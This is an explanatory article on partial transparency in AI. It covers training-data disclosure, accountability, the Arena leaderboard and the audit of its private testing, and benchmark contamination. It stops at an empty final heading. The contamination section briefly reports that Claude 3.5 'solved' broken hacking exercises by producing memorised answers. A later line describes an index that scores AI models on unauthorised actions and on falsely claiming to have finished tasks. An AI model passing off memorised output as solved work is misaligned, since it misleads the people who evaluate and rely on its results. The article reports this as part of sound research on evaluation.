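# Partial transparency in AI: leaderboards, restricted data access and released data subsets

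## Training data, disclosure and accountability

Partial transparency in artificial intelligence means giving outsiders some information about an AI model or its training data without publishing all of that data. It includes public leaderboards of model scores, rankings of companies by how much they disclose, legally required summaries of training data, released samples, and supervised access for courts or researchers. These arrangements matter because most developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep their training data private. Authors, regulators, researchers and people whose personal details appear on the web all have questions about that data, and each arrangement provides answers to only some of them.

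### What a training corpus contains

A training corpus is all the data that a developer uses to train a model. Developers measure its size in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses general text, mostly from the web. Later stages use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Midtraining strengthens skills such as mathematics and coding, and post-training turns the model into an assistant using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable solutions.

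The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers to disclose all of this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtrained them on 100 billion. A last stage, which taught the models to handle long documents, used 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model with similar proportions: 10 trillion tokens of broad data, another trillion from the same corpus under a stricter quality filter, and 0.9 trillion for long documents, reasoning and agent data. Nobody can read a corpus this large. Reading Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 3.87 billion documents would take more than 120 years at one second per document.

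The contents of a training dataset depend on a long series of choices. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, text full of symbols or repetition, and anything a language classifier did not identify as English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies cut that number by 67 percent, and removing near-copies cut the remainder by 23 percent. A final pass stripped out repeated passages such as page headers and footers, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

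Software then sorted the pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 grades of quality. To find good proportions for the training mix, the team trained many small models on different mixtures, fitted a regression that predicts test performance from the proportions, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted result. Within each topic, the team favoured the highest-graded pages, repeating some of them up to seven times. Web text shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion, while code grew from 137 billion to 409 billion because the team used much of it more than once.

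An outsider learns little from the name of a data source. Most of Olmo 3's data came from Common Crawl, but the final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, a little over one percent of the number in the crawl (many of the others were duplicates). Most developers disclose about as much as the names of their sources, or less. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against criteria from a published transparency index. Developers had adequately reported the size of the pretraining data for 37 of them, its composition by subject domain for three, and its composition by language for two. Disclosure also does not reliably improve from one release to the next. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and gave the share of each. The Llama 3.1 report explains the data processing more fully than the Llama 2 report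 did, but Meta never brought back the list of sources.

### Disclosure as the first step of accountability

People who ask for training data to be public usually also want developers to answer for what they used. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has an enforceable duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face sanctions. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply this definition to machine learning and argue that any concrete scheme has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. For training data, the actor is normally the developer. The conduct might be copying a novel without a licence or keeping somebody's medical record, and the forum might be the novelist,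 a data protection authority, a court or a newspaper.

A forum can be a single person or the general public, and definitions differ on who must initiate the process. According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), Bovens expects the actor to keep the forum regularly informed, whereas Lindberg's definition lets the party that delegated the power demand an account at any time. A summary on a company's website fits Bovens's definition, while a court order fits Lindberg's. In either case, providing information is only the first step. A novelist who reads on a website that a model was trained on "publicly available data" cannot ask a follow-up question, check the answer, or impose consequences if it is false.

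*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) is the best-known critique of treating publication as sufficient. It lists ten limitations of the ideal that seeing into a system is enough to know how it works and to govern it. Several apply directly to training data. Exposure changes little if the exposed party is powerful enough to ignore it. Releasing too many records can hide the one that matters, as when an organisation responds to a request for its files by printing all of them on paper. Publication also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, and any snapshot goes out of date as the system changes.

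Ananny and Crawford go further and doubt that looking inside a system is the right aim. They would rather have observers look across it, at the people, institutions and practices that surround the code and the data. This is persuasive for some questions, since reading a corpus will not explain why a hospital trusted a model's advice. But looking inside is still worthwhile for fairly plain questions of fact. Inspecting a corpus would largely settle whether a developer copied a particular novel into it.

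Kemper and Kolkman argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience to examine what becomes visible. The scale of training data makes such an audience hard to find. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of FineWeb, a refined collection of web text, at up to 15 trillion tokens and 44 terabytes. Most novelists cannot search a dataset that large, though a research group with a large computing budget can.

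### How much disclosure a given purpose needs

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) systematically examines how much transparency a given purpose requires. It first sorts disclosures by what the developer hands over.

| Level | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources and processing of the data; whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material |
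| 1b. Supply chain information | How, when and from whom the data came; licences, consent, vendors, contracts, treatment of data workers |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no to the question whether a given document is in the corpus |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, a set of samples, or the instructions that generated it |
| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for one or more parts of training and testing |

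A higher level of disclosure does not always include everything a lower level provides. Someone with the full dataset can work out its size, run membership queries and draw samples, but cannot tell from the text whether the people in it gave consent or what the annotators earned, because those facts concern how the dataset was made. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide to the European Open Source AI Index, instead classifies disclosures by whom they help: a list of sources mainly helps people assessing rights, the exact mixture helps theorists, the filtering method helps those who want to replicate the work, and the full dataset helps open-source developers. A dataset may therefore deserve an "open data" label without giving a particular reader the information they need.

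Shen and colleagues then match each goal to the least disclosure that would serve it. For example, a woman may want to know whether a model was trained on her name and likeness. From documentation she can learn that the corpus contains some kind of personal information, but she needs membership access to find out whether it includes hers. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that mandates such access. She might learn something by questioning the model if it produces her address, but she can't conclude anything if it doesn't, because a model can retain text that it never repeats. Even with membership access, she would do better to search for an email address or a sentence that only she has written, since a common name will match thousands of strangers.

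An author checking for her book needs membership access too. Her query is easier to frame because a book is long and distinctive, but it is hard to define a match. A search for identical strings of words will find a verbatim copy but miss a translation or a close paraphrase, and it may return quotations from reviews when the book itself is absent. If the developer replies that the book is not in the corpus, she cannot verify this without access, and even confirmation that it is there does not tell her how much it mattered to the model. A European Parliament report goes beyond current practice by calling for an itemised list of every copyrighted work. But according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), none of the European and American instruments it compares would make developers disclose any measure of a work's influence on the model's output.

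In the third case, an auditor judges how well the data represents a society or a product's customers. Yes-or-no answers are of little use to her because they cover only the documents she thought to ask about. According to Shen and colleagues, she needs at least a sufficiently large random sample, or else the full data. The source of the sample also matters. Code makes up about 1.5 percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's pool of cleaned text but 6.9 percent in the mix that trained the model, so an auditor who sampled the pool would underestimate code's share of the training data. Shen and colleagues also caution that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since developers can give extra weight to under-represented groups during training.

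### Accuracy, completeness and binding

A disclosure is accurate if its statements are true, and complete if it omits nothing relevant. It is binding if it describes the exact data used to train the model, rather than an earlier version, a larger pool or a tidied copy.

When the disclosure consists of documents, part of this has a simple mathematical form. Let *T* be the set of documents that trained the model and *D* the set that the developer disclosed. Shen and colleagues borrow two terms from the evaluation of search engines:

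- precision = |*D* ∩ *T*| / |*D*|, the share of the disclosed documents that the developer really used;
- recall = |*D* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|, the share of the used documents that the developer disclosed.

If a developer with a corpus the size of Olmo 3's published 39 million documents from it, all genuine, precision would be perfect but recall would be one percent. Readers could not tell from the published set that the other 99 percent was missing. Both fractions also assume that *T* belongs to one identified model, which binding has to establish.

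A model's training data can differ from the dataset its developers name, even when no one intends to mislead. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the pretraining mix released by the Allen Institute is a reconstruction of what the training runs sampled. It includes every document that contributed at least one token, so it contains all the tokens the model trained on. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes models trained on the same mix. In the web portion, repeated passages were marked in 14.3 percent of the documents, but there were no instructions for removing them, so the SwaFlow team left them in. Two groups can thus truthfully name the same public dataset and still have trained on different text. The problem is worse when documentation is carried over from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman credited a model with its predecessor's disclosures only if the developer had explicitly stated that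 they still applied.

Completeness is the hardest to establish. An outsider can probe precision by looking for signs that the model learned from the disclosed documents, which she already has. To probe recall, she needs documents that are in *T* but not in *D*, which she does not have. If she suspects that a specific collection was used, such as a known archive of pirated books, she can obtain a copy and test the model for traces of it. Without a specific suspicion, she has nothing to test, and studying the disclosed documents more closely will not help because they do not show what was left out.

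One undisclosed document is enough to refute a developer's claim to have released all of a model's training data, but confirming the claim requires the whole corpus and some assurance that nothing else went into the model. Blankvoort notes that developers often publish the data from fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model into an assistant, but keep the pretraining data proprietary. Some claim full openness while obscuring some of the earlier models theirs are built on.

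### Why developers withhold data

Developers' reasons for secrecy deserve consideration, but different reasons apply to different material. The case for trade secrecy is strongest for the training recipe, which includes the data mixture and filters. To find good proportions for its mixture, the Olmo team ran three rounds of experiments, with a rule of thumb of training about five small models per data category in each round. A competitor who reads the resulting proportions can skip this work. In 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. As Shen and colleagues recount, xAI argued that the law compels it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will, and that the summaries would benefit competitors more than consumers. The argument has some force against publishing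 mixtures and filters, but much less against telling an author whether her book is in the corpus.

Personal data is a reason to be wary of full release in particular, because crawlers pick up documents that nobody meant to circulate. The Olmo team screened its collection of PDFs for sensitive personal information, using one model to detect it and another to judge whether the type of document was meant for the public, and removed 4.9 percent of the files. No such filter catches everything, and a published corpus is practically impossible to recall. However, a corpus can be opened partially. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 memo by Yacine Jernite, points to the ROOTS corpus, which researchers can request for specific needs and other people can search through a tool that blanks out potentially sensitive details.

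The security argument against disclosure is that details of a system help attackers. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, compare it with a much older dispute in computer security. They grant that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder. But the field, starting with the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, came to reject relying on concealment as the main protection, because flaws in a hidden system go unfixed for longer. The same reasoning applies to a developer's filters and choice of sources, which are design choices. It is not a reason to publish the private letters that slipped through, and Hall and colleagues do not ask for every detail to be public.

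The effort involved also discourages disclosure, since nobody has settled how to describe terabytes of text in a form that people can use. Exposure to lawsuits is probably a stronger deterrent. Hugging Face observes that Meta's description of its training data shrank to a single paragraph for Llama 2, after a copyright suit had raised the company's use of Books3, a collection of books, in training the first Llama. Shen and colleagues think a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule if obeying it would supply evidence for a costlier copyright or privacy claim. Outsiders have less cause to respect this reason for withholding data than any other, because they often ask about the data precisely because they may have such a claim.

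## Capability leaderboards and how their scores can mislead

Developers who keep their training data private still want the public to know how good their models are. Much of the comparison between models happens on capability leaderboards, which rank them by their scores on tests or by users' votes. Leaderboards give less access to training data than any other partial transparency measure, because outsiders see only how the finished models perform. The best-known example is Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and then Arena.

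Arena is also a large business, valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026 according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by its law firm, Cooley. By June its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led a further $200 million investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena sells the paid service to businesses and to the model labs themselves, according to *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. Arena argues that the industry needs a neutral third party to measure models. A company can try to be neutral towards its customers, as auditing firms do, but selling to the labs whose models it ranks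 gives outsiders more reason to examine Arena's rules and data.

### How votes become scores

In what Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt and sees two answers, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Arena chooses the two models and shows their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation should not sway the voter.

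Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that assigns each competitor one score and calculates the chance of each result from the difference between two scores. If models *i* and *j* have scores *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ on Arena's scale, then

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)/400)).

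If two models have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 50 points raises that to 57 percent, 100 points to 64 percent, and 400 points to 91 percent, or odds of ten to one. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful. The ranking software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. People often call these Elo scores, after the chess ratings, but *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that Elo gives recent games more weight, whereas Arena assumes that models don't change and weights votes equally regardless of date.

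Score gaps among the top models are small. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) notes that on 4 May only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena's website. It puts the first model's chance of beating the fiftieth at 53 percent. The rating formula gives 57 percent, which is still close to even (the paper's figure seems to come from using *e* instead of 10 as the base).

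Because its scores link all the models, Arena can compare two that voters have never compared directly. This works only if the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at two to one, and B beats C at two to one, A must beat C at four to one. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their decisive battles, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3 percent. Closely related models differ in only a few details, and those details decide the vote. The scores therefore give slightly wrong odds to a developer comparing a new version of a model with the old one. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, the order of the leaderboard barely changed.

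A single score also averages over voters who want different things. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to about 89,000 comparisons in 116 languages and found far more agreement within a language or language family than across all voters. Grok-4 ranked in the top five of 52 models overall but last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of these groups are small, so individual ranks are uncertain. Even so, the overall ranking mostly reflects the languages with the most voters, and buyers in Cairo and Chicago could reasonably choose different models.

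The formula also assumes unbiased sampling, meaning that the votes behind a model's score are a fair draw from the results it would get in general. Arena corrects for pairing some models more often than others by giving less weight to each vote from a frequent pairing and more to each vote from a rare one. This correction cannot help when a developer looks at several scores and publishes only the highest, because the discarded results never enter the public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most thorough outside audit of Arena, is largely about this problem. According to the later paper on hacking, deliberate manipulation is possible on any leaderboard that uses Bradley-Terry, even an impartially run one.

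### What Arena makes public

Arena discloses more about how it works than most developers do about their training data. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it publishes its ranking code, a log of changes to its methods, a list of retired models and a fraction of the data it collects. Arena says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data."

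Bakshi and colleagues used three of these releases. The largest holds 1,799,991 votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. The two smaller ones also include the models' answers. One has 106,134 votes from June to August 2024, and the other has 135,634 votes on 53 newer models from April to July 2025. These releases have supported serious research, including the two studies of voting patterns described above. But Arena chose these subsets, and like a developer's released documents, they do not show what was left out.

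Besides listing new models, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes to how scores are calculated. In May 2026, the company began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. It found that these voters favoured the model on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to, so it added terms to the Bradley-Terry fit to correct for both biases. Anyone who used the scores before and after can see what changed and why. In a July 2026 entry, however, Arena limited the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards without giving a reason.

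Developers can enter unreleased models in Arena under anonymous labels. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each model unless the developer withdraws it first. Arena then reports the result privately to the developer and removes the model. Developers can test several variants this way "subject to our system's constraints", but the policy doesn't specify a maximum number. If a developer later releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also promises that at least 20 percent of battles will be between publicly available models only, so up to 80 percent may include an unreleased model.

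Arena has also changed the policy's wording. A version dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of how Arena might depart from showing all models equally often. The current text keeps the exception for "overall user experience" but drops the example.

### The audit and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Its main charge is that Arena's policies favoured a few large companies. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere and another at the Allen Institute for AI. Both organisations enter models on Arena, so these authors had a stake in the matter. The team say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models, Aya Expanse, appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.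 Their stake is a good reason to check the paper's claims against its data, though some of that data is easier to check than the rest.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" takes nearly all of its 2 million battles from Arena's public releases. It also uses 14,300 leaderboard records from those releases, covering January 2024 to April 2025, to estimate how often each model appeared and when Arena retired it. Two other sources were private. Arena gave Cohere 43,729 battles involving Cohere's own models, and Cohere kept the prompts that Arena sent to its servers, 197,217 of which the paper analyses. None of these sources showed which unreleased models were being tested, because Arena removes private battles from the data it publishes.

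Singh and colleagues had to scrape Arena's website to find the unreleased models. Between January and March 2025, their program took part in 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. In each one it asked the two models who they were, which also made Arena discard the vote. It then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and declared a tie. The researchers matched the answers to companies and identified 64 private models from 10 providers, plus 14 more that they could not match to a company. This method can misattribute a model, since models sometimes give the wrong name. Several of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand.

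*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard leading up to the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that process images. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. The paper found none from academic labs. Its abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, doesn't name Meta but adds that the provider then published one model, which ranked second.

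In its reply, Arena did not dispute the count of 27 but objected to the description of private testing as an unstated policy that favoured some companies. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That comparison is weaker than it looks because, according to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested privately before and entered its variants that year as part of the audit. Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers can test multiple variants. The general rules were evidently public, but a small lab could have read them without realising it could enter 27 models.

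"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports an experiment on the live leaderboard. In March 2025, the researchers submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, since the models were identical, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company allowed to see both scores and publish one would choose 1069 and gain from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

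### How much picking the best variant adds

The two sides disagreed most sharply about the size of this advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests 20 variants and found that its best score was about 50 points above what a single entry would get. Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A short calculation explains most of the difference, even though Arena's smaller estimate is for more tests.

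Suppose a developer enters *N* variants that all have the same true score *μ*. Each measured score is *μ* plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The expected value of the highest measured score is

E[highest of *N*] = *μ* + *c*(*N*) × *σ*,

where *c*(*N*) is about 1.54 for 10 variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly, so the difference between 20 and 50 tests matters much less than the size of *σ*. Dividing each side's result by its multiplier gives the spread it assumed. The simulation implies 50 / 1.87, or about 27 points, and Arena's figure implies 11 / 2.25, or about 5.

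| Variants tested | *c*(*N*) | Expected gain if the spread is 5 points | Expected gain if the spread is 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 42 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 61 |

A spread of 5 points is close to what chance alone produces. After *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 347 / √*n* points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 after 1,000, the minimum in Arena's policy. Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, but they use an approximate multiplier, √(2 ln *N*), that is too high for small *N*. The exact multiplier gives about 14. The two sides are therefore only about 3 points apart for identical models.

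A spread of 27 requires the variants to differ in quality. Arena objected that the simulation's variance was chosen arbitrarily, and there is little evidence for it. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is consistent with a spread of 27, but it is only one pair. Still, a developer that tests 20 variants presumably expects them to differ, so a spread of 5 is probably too low in practice.

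Singh and colleagues' audit also gives inconsistent figures. A summary box reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, whereas the main text and appendix report 50 points from 20. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would need a spread of 65 points in the variants' scores. In its reply, Arena disputes a claim of "100+ points", so the box may be left over from an earlier version. The 50-point figure in the main text is the one to use.

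Only the part of the spread that comes from chance fades with new votes. If 20 variants have a total spread of 27 points and chance alone would produce a spread of 6.3, chance makes up only about 5 percent of the variance. Nearly 3 points of the 50-point gain are then luck, and the other 47 reflect voters' real preference for the model. Arena is therefore right that a large gain has to come from a better model, if "better" means better liked by Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias, which makes sense only if the score is supposed to describe the developer's typical variant instead of the one it released.

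Their complaint about fairness still holds after this correction. In another of their simulations, a family of models with a lower average score overtakes a better family because its developer could try several variants and the rival could enter only one. The public ranking also leaves out the other 19 results, so even when it is accurate about the winner, it can be an incomplete record of the developer's work. Even the small gain from luck can move a model up several places when the top 50 models are within 50 points of one another.

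New votes remove the effect of luck only gradually. In its reply, Arena said it planned to label a score provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. If Arena keeps the earlier votes in the calculation, a model with 3,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 new ones would still have about three-fifths of the gain it got from luck. The tag that Arena introduced in September 2025 applies to any model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants, and the current policy requires "enough" new votes without giving a number.

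Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger remedies, neither of which Arena has adopted. They wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on how many variants each provider can test at once, perhaps three. Publishing every score would solve most of the problem, since readers could see that a top model was the best of 27 variants and discount its score accordingly. But it would also expose failed experiments to competitors, which might lead some developers to stop testing on Arena.

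### Who receives the prompts and votes

Each battle also produces data that developers can train on. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt that Arena sends to it. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can ask Arena for 20 percent of the data involving its models. Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles its models had played. By their estimate, OpenAI received 20.4 percent, Google 19.2 percent and proprietary models overall 61.4 percent. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7 percent, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 percent. The study classified models by licence, so "fully open-source" means that a model has a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, not necessarily that its training corpus is public.

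Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8 percent instead of the official 40.9 percent because it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. In the current version of the paper, the two open categories add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's number, so most of the disagreement was over which models to call open. The data is concentrated under either definition, since two companies received about as much as all the open models combined.

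Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. In the scraped battles, the most frequent OpenAI and Google models appeared in about 34 percent of battles on their highest day, compared with about 3 percent for the Allen Institute's. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to make the site more pleasant to use. The daily figures are rough. The OpenAI figure comes from 34 appearances in 100 battles, and choosing each provider's highest day favors days that were high by chance, just as private testing favors scores that were high by chance. Still, neither side disputes that leading models appeared more often, and more appearances give a model's developer more data.

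Singh and colleagues tested the effect of Arena data by fine-tuning three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They evaluated each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons, the version with 30 percent Arena data won 42.7 percent, and the version with 70 percent won 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, the three versions scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the Arena data had not improved the model's general knowledge.

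The paper describes the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as a relative gain of 112 percent. Arena rejected this as a claim about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. The paper cites a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings, but that correlation describes models in general and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment does not show how many places a company would gain on Arena, but it is good evidence that training on one month's prompts could help with the next month's. Arena's main attraction is that its questions are always new, yet in Cohere's records 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. This is a mild form of train-test overlap, in which test questions are also in the training data.

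In the last part of the audit, Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had "silently" dropped out of Arena, meaning that they averaged 10 battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. The two counts add up to more than the 243 models in the study, so some models must be in both, and those did not drop out silently because Arena had listed them. The finding is still serious, because Arena had nearly stopped testing at least 158 models without listing them as retired. Models with open weights or open-source licences were somewhat more likely to drop out, at 88 to 89 percent compared with 80 percent for proprietary ones.

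Retiring models can distort the ranking because users' questions change. Russian prompts grew from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but left Arena in 2023 keeps a score based mostly on English. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the second kind gradually replacing the first. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order. They exaggerated the differences between tasks (one model beat another 90 percent of the time on the first task and 20 percent on the second), so the simulation shows that distortion is possible but doesn't measure its size on Arena. Arena did not contest the count of retired models and promised to mark them clearly. Its current policy provides for a public list of every model retired from battles, so the audit seems to have had a lasting effect here.

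### What a leaderboard holds a developer to

A leaderboard can help hold developers accountable for their claims about performance. If a company advertises its model as the best available, anyone can check where Arena's voters place it, and the company cannot edit the result. Singh and colleagues noted in 2025 that nothing guaranteed that the model Arena scored was the one the public got. Under Arena's current policy, a developer that wants a score before its model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. This is an example of accountability in Bovens's sense, with Arena as the forum and removal as the sanction. It is also a test of binding, applied to the model instead of the data. The policy does not explain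 how Arena would detect a difference, and detecting one would be hard if the model runs only on the developer's servers.

Arena's scores do not show what a model was trained on. The Bradley-Terry calculation uses only who won each battle, so a model trained on licensed books could have the same score as one trained on books downloaded from a pirate archive. Arena's listing rules require a model to be available to the public, but they do not require its developer to disclose the training data. In January 2026, Arena added two versions of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 to the same leaderboard as models whose developers disclose almost nothing about their data. The scores do not reflect that difference in disclosure. Arena's newer Alignment Index, which ranks models by failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task, also covers only behaviour.

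If a model does much better on Arena than on other tests, its developer may have trained it on Arena's prompts. But the developer could also have chosen the best of many variants or, as Singh and colleagues point out, used the prompts only to decide how much weight to give its other data sources. An outsider cannot tell from the score which explanation is correct. Arena adds to the uncertainty because it gives developers the conversations from their unreleased models "to help them improve their models", and its policy does not require them to disclose whether they train on those conversations.

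## Test questions in the training data

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, use a fixed list of questions. This makes them more prone to train-test overlap, also called contamination, than Arena, where visitors keep typing new questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to a change in who controls the data. The designer of a test used to specify both the training data and the test questions. Developers now choose their own training data and often keep it private, while other people write the test questions and often publish them.

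Test questions reach a training corpus in several ways. Crawlers copy them from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Many tests also reuse public text, so a model may have trained on the Wikipedia article behind a reading question but not on the question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, identifies two more ways, through artificial training data that developers generate from benchmark problems and through public datasets that include test questions. Researchers also give a developer their test questions when they test a model on the developer's servers. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42 percent of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way.

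Some of the exposure is deliberate and legitimate, because many benchmarks come with practice questions that developers may train on (the training split) and separate test questions (the test split). For two such benchmarks, the K2-Horizon team removed only the text that matched the test split. Training on practice questions can still make a model better at one benchmark's style of question than at the general skill being tested.

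A high score on an exposed benchmark can mean that the model can solve such problems or that it remembers these particular ones, and the score is the same either way. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recounts the best-known early example. In March 2023, Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 20 problems, the chance of all ten being in the older group would have been about 1 in 185,000. The newer problems may have been somewhat harder, but memory is the more likely explanation.

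Unsolvable tasks give clearer evidence of memorisation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the research lab Transluce that Claude 3.5 had "solved" broken hacking exercises by producing memorised answers.

### Matching word sequences

Developers usually check for overlap by searching the corpus for long runs of identical words. The K2-Horizon team split each test item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage. Its software indexed every run of eight tokens in these pieces and searched each training document for them. It then scored the matches, giving rare phrases more weight than common ones and requiring short questions to match more closely than long ones. The team deleted documents that scored 0.85 or higher. It found little contamination, though its figures leave out the Arabic corpus and some of the fine-tuning data.

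Text can match even when the test question was not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that a public corpus overlapped with the LSAT, the American law school admission test, in the stock phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list". *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) points out that multiple-choice questions can also match because their answer options have the same layout. Developers use different lengths for the matching runs of text and different thresholds, so their overlap percentages are hard to compare. *Excess Separability* (2026) gives the example of two well-known analyses, one of GPT-3's data and one of the web corpus C4, which used different lengths and cleaned the text differently.

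Missed matches are a bigger problem. In the 2023 experiments on rephrased questions, models trained on reworded items from three popular benchmarks scored as high as GPT-4. The check also misses translated questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes web text machine-translated into 36 languages. Its team removed benchmark matches from the English source text for its own training experiments but did not decontaminate the corpus it released, so anyone who trains on that corpus cannot rely on the check.

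### The same problem in different words

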